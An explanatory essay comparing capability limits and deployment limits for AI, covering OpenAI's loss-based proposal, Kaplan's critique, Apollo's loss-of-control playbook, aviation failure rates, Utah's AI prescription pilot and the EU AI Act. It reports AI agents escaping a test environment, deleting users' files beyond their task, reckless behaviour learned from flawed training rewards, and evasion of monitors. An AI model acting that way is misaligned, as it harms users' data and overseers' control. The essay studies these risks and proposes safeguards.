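*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. Pachocki also expects today's main ways of auditing models to get worse. Under the proposal, developers would therefore agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specified milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a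 model's written reasoning.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

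Altman and Brockman are mainly worried about losing control. In a passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), they argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The same reasoning applies to accidents, because people can't catch mistakes in work they don't understand. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Monitoring directly affects the share of errors that go uncaught, so this condition is probably more useful for accidents than the perplexity score.

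### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for doing them well.

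*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

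A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, though on a smaller scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to show the least a model can do, but not the most.

Kaplan's other objections appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by a Chinese news site. A developer could avoid the limit with almost no drawback by changing its training so that the loss got worse while the model stayed just as strong. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This matters for accidents because Anthropic had earlier traced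 some of Mythos Preview's reckless behaviour to training that rewarded it, and a limit on pretraining could lead developers to do more training of that kind.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model would seem to have reached Pachocki's window, while the first would seem far from it. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would largely fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for the difference was not hard.

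Kaplan would add three measurements: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would verify them. These measurements would make a better basis for a limit, but a capability score can't show how many accidents a model will cause, since that depends on the job. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, makes a similar point about perplexity, which "cannot tell you what an agent will do when handed an API key" (a code that gives software access to a service).

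Measurements of oversight would be more informative about accidents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measurement of how well the company can oversee and intervene in its agents' actions. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that progress in monitoring deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

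### Limits on how people use a system

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out a method for choosing deployment limits. The method focuses on a system's surroundings because researchers don't yet understand well enough how its capabilities and tendencies contribute to a loss of control.

Stix and colleagues start with the deployment context, meaning the system's job and the environment in which it works. The deployer decides whether the context is high-stakes, as critical infrastructure, military work and AI research are, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. The second step covers affordances, the resources through which the system can affect the world, such as a connection to a file store. The deployer asks whether the job needs each one and what else the system could do with it.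 The third step covers permissions, the actions the system may take with those resources. Stix and colleagues recommend granting only the permissions the job requires, which security engineers call least privilege.

An agent that renumbers pages needs to edit one document and doesn't need to delete anything. With permissions limited to that, Claude could still have misnumbered William Baude's pages, but it couldn't have deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes, however badly it misunderstood the request.

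Most of the playbook is about events far worse than lost files, up to human extinction. Its argument also covers accidents, because Stix and colleagues expect that "pure malfunctions", which don't involve misalignment, might still happen occasionally even if researchers solved alignment. They think such a malfunction could set off a loss of control if the system had wide enough permissions.

The same AI system can be more or less dangerous depending on what surrounds it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of industrial accidents to AI. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part quickly affects the next. An AI agent whose work waits overnight in a queue is loosely coupled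 to the rest of a company. If its output immediately triggers payments, orders and messages to customers, it is tightly coupled, and an error can spread before anyone understands what has happened.

### Lower failure rates where failure is worse

Engineers in other industries already set different requirements for different jobs. American and European guidance for airliners sorts failures by their consequences. A "major" failure, such as one that significantly increases the crew's workload, should happen less than once in 100,000 flight hours. For a "hazardous" failure, which could seriously injure or kill a few people on board, the limit is once in 10 million hours, and for a "catastrophic" one, which would usually destroy the aircraft, it is once in a billion.

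The billion comes from a rough calculation. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them:

(1 in 10 million) ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for electronic safety systems, also has a scale, with four levels. For equipment that works continuously, the lowest level requires less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the highest requires less than one in 100 million. A factory chooses the level according to how much risk the equipment has to remove.

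These rules work much like the calculation for the invoice company, which needs an error rate 800 times lower for sending payments than for drafting entries. But AI developers can't simply copy the numbers. Nobody can test a part for a billion hours (about 114,000 years), so engineers reach such figures by combining parts that fail independently. If two parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Two copies of an AI model are unlikely to be independent, because they have learned the same mistakes.

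Aviation authorities require stricter development and testing of ordinary software where an error would be worse, instead of estimating how often it will fail. Tighter permissions and separate safeguards for AI agents are probably more realistic than a promise of one failure in a billion hours.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a deployment limit that loosens in stages. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the system's decisions after it makes them, and after that they check a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

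The list limits how much harm a mistake can do from the start. Isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, is sold as a pill in the United States, so the system can't prescribe it. A wrong cream can still do harm, but usually much less.

Approval in advance can stop an error before it reaches the patient. Review afterwards can't, although a physician may be able to contact the patient before the treatment does much harm. Sampling mostly shows how often the system goes wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system treats 1,000 patients a week and makes an error in 1% of cases, while a physician checks 50. About ten patients a week would get a wrong prescription, and the physician would see on average one of these every two weeks. The physician would have a 40% chance of finding at least one error in the first week and an 87% chance within four weeks, but by then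 about 40 patients would have had a wrong prescription.

The early stages provide only limited evidence. If physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, that falls to about 0.6%. A system that makes a mistake in one of every 200 cases on average would still have an 8% chance of making none in 500. Five hundred correct results may be enough to trust the system with acne creams, but they would be weak support for letting it prescribe a drug that can kill.

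The legal terms are also narrow. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes the state's rules for 12 months, and only for the service that Nolla proposed. The state doesn't endorse the technology, and patients who suffer physical harm largely keep their right to sue, which gives the company a reason to care about harm to others. Utah added two other pilots at about the same time, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy, and treated them separately, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

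### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates both particular uses and general models. It bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and classes others as high-risk, including ranking job applicants, judging people's creditworthiness and helping to run critical infrastructure. Developers of high-risk systems must make them suitably accurate and allow people to oversee them effectively, which includes enabling those people to stay aware of automation bias. These duties don't apply to a model that only summarises meetings, but a company takes them on if it builds that model into a tool for choosing whom to hire.

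The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute, the number of calculations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. This threshold isn't strictly a capability limit, because developers may build models above it if they meet these duties.

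The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission enforce them with fines from August 2026. Most high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

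Compute is easier to count than ability, but the connection between them keeps changing. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 5 × 10²⁵ operations today would need only about 5.6 × 10²⁴ in two years, and would drop below the European threshold with its abilities unchanged. Something like this is already affecting higher thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 counts a model as a frontier model above 10²⁶ operations. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. (The Commission can also designate models below its threshold, which helps.)

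The Act's list of high-risk uses also leaves out tasks like renumbering a syllabus and rebuilding a testing environment, although agents doing those jobs deleted thousands of files. The Act sorts uses mainly by subject, such as hiring or credit, but the damage in those accidents depended on what the agent had permission to delete.

### Competition, measurement error and users who ignore restrictions

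Competition weakens both kinds of limit. A company that stops at an agreed capability limit may lose customers to one that doesn't. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and said that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI wants shared rules for this reason. Research would continue even if every company complied. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that better training methods would keep accumulating while a limit on models was in place, and preferred limits on compute or delays before deployment.

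Far more companies have to follow deployment limits. A firm that pays a clerk to approve payments has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems broader permissions. Regulators can resist this pressure more easily in an industry that already requires licences. Prescribing drugs already required a licence, so Nolla needed Utah's permission before it could start, but a company can let an agent reorganise its office files without one.

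A capability limit based on a misleading measure can stop the wrong model. A limit on loss, for example, would have stopped GPT-4.5 instead of o3. Deployment limits are hard to apply because they require proof that errors are rare enough. To show with 95% confidence that its system makes errors in less than one invoice in 40,000, the company would need to process about 120,000 invoices in a row correctly, which would take ten years.

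It would be easier to lower the stakes. Suppose the company lets the system pay invoices of up to $250 by itself, so that an uncaught error costs no more than that, and only draft entries for the rest, as before. With an error rate of 0.1%, expected harm is at most

1,000 × 0.001 × 0.8 × $250 = $200 a month

The system that seemed unacceptable at $8,000 a month now passes, though it is no more reliable. The company could also check an error rate of 0.1% with about 3,000 correct invoices in a row, which would take three months.

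Users who ignore restrictions are a bigger problem for deployment limits. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "practical drift", in which staff gradually stop following written procedures because it is more efficient and a good safety record encourages them. A company might require two people to approve every large payment and find a year later that one of them clicks "approve" without looking. Restrictions that the computer enforces, such as the read-only access that would have stopped Replit's coding assistant, are more reliable. But someone with administrator rights can remove them, and users who run a model on their own machines control all of them.

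A capability limit avoids this problem for systems above it, but gives no protection against careless use of the systems below.

### Combining the two

The two kinds of limit have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both, for different purposes. A capability limit can guard against dangers that grow with capability, and against systems whose work nobody can monitor. For systems below that limit, each use can have its own maximum error rate, with permissions that match the stakes. Developers would need to pass OpenAI's monitoring test before building or releasing a more capable model, but passing wouldn't automatically allow every customer to give that model control of a bank account.

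The rules also have to cover developers' own use of their models. Anthropic's most severe incidents with Mythos Preview happened inside the company, before the model's system card came out, so a limit that applied only from public release would not have covered them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Reece quotes the promise and thinks it would be effective against a runaway loop of self-improvement, though 14 days isn't long. It is a deployment limit, since Anthropic may still build the model and use it for other work during those 14 days. Staff could also use the time to look for dangerous mistakes, but they could easily miss rare ones.

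When developers pass a capability limit, their customers could repeat something like Utah's stages, starting with a short list of permitted actions and human approval of every decision. They would need to go back a stage if the sampled decisions contained too many errors, and again after a major change of model, because 500 good decisions by the old model are only partial evidence about the new one. Going slowly is especially important if a new safeguard was the reason for raising the limit, because the safeguard may only have brought the system into the "dangerous valley", where release is worthwhile for the developer but not for society.
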